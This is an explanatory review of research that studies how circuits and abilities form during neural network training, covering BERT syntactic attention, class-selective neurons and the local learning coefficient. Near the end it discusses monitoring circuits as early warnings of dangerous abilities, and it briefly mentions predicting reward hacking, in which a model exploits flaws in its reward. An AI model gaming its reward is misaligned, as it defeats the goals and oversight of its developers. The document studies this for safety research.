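The prepared networks did better on the harder task, but the experiment doesn't show that preparation saves training time. They trained for 2,000 epochs in total and saw two sets of 2,048 sequences, whereas the others apparently had 1,000 epochs and one set. A fair comparison would test both stages together against a single run with the same total length and amount of data. For larger models, Odonnat and colleagues only hypothesise that the same mechanism explains why the choice of training data matters. Developers of a language model would also first have to know which circuit they want to prepare and which simpler text requires it.

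## What can watching a circuit form show that the finished model cannot?

When Odonnat and colleagues moved a network from an easier task to a harder one, an attention head kept its flaw of attending to digits that have no bearing on the answer. The final weights show the flaw but not its origin. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that interpretability often runs into this limit because it mostly studies models after training. A structure in a finished model may be important to how the model works, or it may be left over from early training. Ablating it can show whether the model still needs it, but not whether it caused an ability to form. To find that out, researchers need the model's training history or an experiment that changes the structure during training.

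### Neurons left over from early training

Biderman and colleagues' example comes from image classifiers, where some neurons respond mainly to one class, such as one breed of dog. These neurons looked promising for interpretability because each seemed to have a single readable meaning. Yet removing them from a trained network often does little harm. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed them through 90 epochs of training in ResNet-50, a standard image network. They measured each neuron's selectivity as

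$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average response to its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average response to all others. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A neuron with responses of 3 and 1 scores 0.5.

In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch and fell again over the next few. Ablating the most selective neurons also did the most damage in those first epochs, but in the finished network it did less damage than ablating neurons at random.

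Ranadive and colleagues then penalized selectivity in these layers. A strong penalty applied from the start of training lowered accuracy throughout. The same penalty applied only after the first epoch made almost no difference, so selectivity here mattered mainly during that epoch. They could not have learned this by ablating the finished network.

The word "remnant" fits only the early and middle layers, because selective neurons in the last layers stayed important throughout training. Biderman and colleagues leave out this restriction. The network could also learn without the early rise in selectivity, though slowly. When Ranadive and colleagues lifted the penalty on selectivity after the first few epochs, the network recovered over more than 20 further epochs. The weakest penalty they tried had little effect at any time.

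### Suppressing a structure in a language model

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment on BERT, a masked language model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's heads attend from a word to its grammatical neighbours, a pattern Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention structure. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may link "nests" to the verb "builds" and another may link it to the adjective "ugly". To measure this structure, the researchers choose the best head for each grammatical relation and count how often its strongest attention falls on the right word.

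With three different random seeds, this score jumped during a steep fall in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Shortly afterwards, the models improved on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair than to the ungrammatical one.

To test whether the structure causes the improvement, Chen and colleagues changed the training loss to

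$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

where $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss, the sum covers all grammatically linked pairs of words, and $\gamma$ adds the strongest attention that any head pays in each direction between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. The table gives results after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks on which they trained the models further before testing them.

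| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppression lowered the grammar score and prevented its sudden rise. A general decline in quality does not easily explain this, because promoting the structure raised the loss even more but left the grammar score unchanged. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical abilities. That is too strong, because the suppressed model kept about 70 per cent of the ordinary model's advantage over chance (a score of 0.5), and they concede that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities. The penalty also discourages attention to grammatical neighbours for any purpose. Since these are often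 nearby words, the model may have lost other useful context too.

When the syntactic structure was suppressed, the loss dropped at around step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a competing strategy that depends less on how close words are to the hidden one. Suppressing the structure for only 3,000 steps gave a slightly better model at step 100,000, though the advantage faded with longer training. When suppression lasted beyond the onset of the competing strategy, the syntactic structure never increased sharply. Ending the suppression midway through that onset produced the worst models.

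### The local learning coefficient

These experiments start from a structure researchers already know. The local learning coefficient (LLC) can reveal stages of training without requiring them to identify a circuit first. It measures how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions.

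Take a setting of the weights $w^*$ at a minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\big)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC (unrelated to the penalty strength above), $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a second geometric quantity that equals 1 in simple cases. When $m = 1$, halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$. Here are three examples with two weights.

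| Loss near the minimum | LLC | Volume left after halving $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 1 | 50% |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^4$ | 0.75 | 59% |
| $w_1^2$ | 0.5 | 71% |

In the last row, $w_2$ has no effect, so the weights have the most freedom and the LLC is lowest. The second derivatives at the minimum are the same in the last two rows, because $w_2^4$ has a second derivative of zero there.

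Nobody can compute this volume directly for a transformer. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimate the LLC by adding noise to the weights of a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_n(w)\big] - \ell_n(w^*)\Big)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples. The average runs over weights sampled with probability proportional to $\exp(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2)$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss and $\gamma$ keeps the samples close to the checkpoint $w^*$. If many nearby weight settings have equally low loss, the loss rises little and the estimate is low. For a single weight with loss $w^2$, ignoring the pull of $\gamma$, the loss rises by $1/(2n\beta)$ on average, so the formula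 correctly gives 0.5.

The idea of using the LLC to find stages comes from Bayesian statistics. With $n$ examples, Bayesian inference favours the region of weights with the lowest value of approximately

$$n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.48 and an LLC of 40. Bayesian inference favors the first up to about 14,400 examples, then switches abruptly to the second, which is more accurate but more complex. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so Hoogland and colleagues treat this only as an analogy.

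### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no feedforward layers. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model's attention heads and predictions.

| Stage | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model learns which token commonly follows another |
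| 2 | Position embeddings become useful, and the model learns longer common sequences |
| 3 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| 4 | Induction heads begin to form, and in-context learning improves |
| 5 | Not determined |

Similar boundaries appeared with other random seeds. The labels are less certain than the boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues chose them after searching through several measures, and something is changing during almost any stretch of early training. The order of stages 3 and 4 seems to contradict the simplified model of Muşat and colleagues, in which the second layer's matching weight grows before the first layer's previous-token weight. But both can be true, because a head scores well as an induction head only once the first layer gives it a clear signal.

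*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* applies the method to single heads by adding noise to only one head's weights. The heads' curves started out alike and then diverged. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions. In the second layer, heads that had memorised many common token sequences had high values, while heads with a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, had low ones.

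The refined LLC can also use a different dataset to measure the loss. Two induction heads had nearly the same value on the training text, but one had a much higher value on program code, so it was predicted to specialise in patterns common in code. As expected, the examples where ablating that head did the most damage tended to involve patterns with punctuation and special characters. Measurements on text generated by a one-layer model gave evidence of a previously unknown circuit, in which heads in both layers cooperate to predict longer sequences.

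All these values are uncertain. The definition assumes a minimum of the loss, which a model in mid-training has probably not reached, and nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer. The refined study therefore relies more on the order of its estimates than on their size. *From Global to Local* (2025) addresses the lack of known values with a benchmark of models whose exact LLC follows from theorems. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) keeps the five stages but uses susceptibilities, a related measure computed for individual tokens. It still lists the fifth stage's main changes as undetermined. According to Barez and colleagues, the refined LLC takes a lot of computation and has so far worked only on toy models.

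### Abruptness and the choice of metric

A score can jump suddenly without a sudden change in the model. If an answer has ten tokens and counts only when all ten are right, raising the accuracy per token from 0.8 to 0.99 raises the score from 0.11 to 0.90. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such metrics create many apparent jumps in ability. Barez and colleagues accept this in some cases but point to sharp changes in continuous measures and in the losses of individual examples. Chen and colleagues still found their transitions when they used continuous metrics and when they plotted them against the size of the weights instead of the number of training steps.

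Their method of dating an onset is more open to the objection. They choose the step $t$ that maximises

$$\big[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\big] - \big[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

for a score $f$ and an interval $\Delta$. This finds the sharpest upward bend in a curve, and even a smooth curve has one. The formula can date a jump but cannot establish that there was one. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that jumps may depend on the training settings and could disappear with better ones.

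### Coincidence and cause

Many heads specialise within the same short period, so a head and an ability can easily appear together by coincidence. Besides penalties and clamping, researchers can use forked runs to test for a causal link. They continue training several times from the same checkpoint and change one factor, such as the order of the data. Barez and colleagues describe forked runs in which poor data caused lasting damage early in training but not later, a difference that a final model could not reveal.

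Even so, an intervention rarely changes only its target. The penalty in BERT affected every head that attended to a grammatical neighbour, and the penalty on selective neurons temporarily made the network predict some classes too often. The strongest case combines the order of events, an intervention, and a control that causes similar general damage without removing the structure. Chen and colleagues' promoted model is partly such a control.

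### Random seeds and rival circuits

Another training run may not produce the same circuit. Barez and colleagues report that abilities usually emerge at similar points across seeds, although some runs differ substantially. Biderman and colleagues reply that an explanation should describe what stays constant across runs, which is rarely the index of a particular head. Heads can exchange roles even within one run. But in some settings the algorithm itself varies between seeds, and models that perform similarly on ordinary tests then behave differently on unusual inputs. A single run cannot show whether a different seed would change the algorithm or only which heads carry it out.

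Chen and colleagues found no correlation across seeds between the strength of syntactic attention and language ability, but this does not refute their causal claim. In the promoted model, grammar improved before syntactic attention had finished rising, so a model may need only a certain level of it. If all ordinary runs pass that level, the remaining differences in syntactic attention need not affect language ability.

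Several circuits can also explain the same behaviour in one model. Biderman and colleagues note that some interpretability methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. Researchers can check for this by applying the method to the initial weights and discounting whatever it finds. Timing can also rule out a proposed circuit that forms only after the behaviour, but it can't separate two circuits that form together. Suppressing each in turn during training might separate them, but the model may then learn a third solution, much as BERT turned to its alternative strategy. Such an experiment shows what training requires under particular conditions, without showing that this is the only way to produce the behaviour.

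### Tasks with clean answers

Much of the detailed evidence comes from tasks that researchers chose because they could work out the ideal solution. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) defend such tasks in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* by comparing them to the simple systems that physicists solve exactly, such as the harmonic oscillator. But they expect a theory of realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases, which implies that exact results from those cases may not carry over to large networks.

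The BERT experiment partly answers the objection, since the model was trained on Wikipedia and books. The LLC stages also come from a model trained on ordinary text, but that model was tiny and had no feedforward layers. Barez and colleagues say nobody has shown that the quantitative results on grokking apply to large-scale pretraining.

### Circuits as an early warning

If a circuit forms before the ability it supports, developers might notice a dangerous ability before it appears in behaviour. In BERT, the syntactic structure formed before grammar improved, and Barez and colleagues cite a similar case in which circuits for recalling facts formed while factual accuracy was still on a plateau.

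The BERT result also shows how hard it would be to use such a warning. Both onsets fall within about 10,000 steps of each other. With $\Delta = 5{,}000$, as in Chen and colleagues' example, the formula requires data from 5,000 steps after the bend, so at least half of the lead time is gone before the bend can be detected. Identifying the sharpest bend in a run also requires data from the whole run. A threshold fixed in advance would avoid waiting for the run to end, but somebody would have to know which structure to measure.

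That knowledge usually comes from a finished model that already has the ability. Nanda and colleagues, for instance, developed their measures of grokking by analysing the final circuit, then applied them to earlier checkpoints. With a new kind of dangerous ability, there would be no finished circuit to analyse. The LLC can be measured without one, but a change in it does not indicate which ability is developing or whether it is harmful. Monitoring a known circuit could also give false reassurance if the model acquired the ability through a different mechanism, and false alarms if the circuit were only a remnant.

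### Predictions made in advance

Most successful forecasts predict a model's behaviour without using its circuits. Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size and training compute before training begins. Barez and colleagues describe a method that fine-tunes small models to predict whether an ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Another method uses measurements taken during training to predict future reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. It reaches an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

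The best example of a prediction made from a mechanism comes from research on grokking. In 2023, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. From this they predicted, and then observed, that a network can lose its ability to generalise when training continues on too little data, and that it can grok only partially. Biderman and others also made a prediction before testing it, that models are more likely to memorise text seen later in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later ones with better methods found one. Predicting which passages a large model will memorise is still an open problem.

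For circuits in language models, the batch-and-context law comes closest to predicting a transition in advance. It predicted when induction heads would form in models left out of the fit, although those runs had already finished. Researchers used saved checkpoints to identify, only afterwards, the LLC stages, the formation of syntactic attention before grammatical ability, and the early growth of the grokking circuit. Barez and colleagues say that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened. They propose a procedure for live training runs in which researchers choose a measure and its acceptable range in advance, intervene if the model leaves that range, and then test whether the intervention worked. Individual steps have worked in separate studies, but no published system carries out the whole procedure at scale.
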